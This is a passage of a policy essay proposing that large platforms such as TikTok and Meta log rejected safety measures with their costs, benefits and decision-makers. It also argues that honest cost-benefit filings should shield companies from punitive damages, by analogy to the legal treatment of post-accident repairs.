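A better rule would require large platforms to record every safety measure they tested and then rejected or weakened, along with its estimated cost, its estimated benefit and the name of whoever made the decision. The regulator would see the full record, and the public would see totals. TikTok's record would have included the proposals to make RETOUCH less prominent, and Meta's would have included universal advertiser verification.

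Companies would write more honest cost-benefit analyses if the law gave them some protection. American courts already protect repairs in a similar way. After an accident, a victim generally cannot use the company's later improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise put off making them. Lawmakers could likewise bar punitive damages based solely on an honest cost-benefit analysis that a company had filed with the regulator on time. Victims could still use the analysis to claim compensation, and a company that hid the analysis or lied about it would lose the protection. This would mean less punishment in cases like *Grimshaw*, but a company would take less legal risk by analyzing safety carefully than by deliberately staying ignorant.
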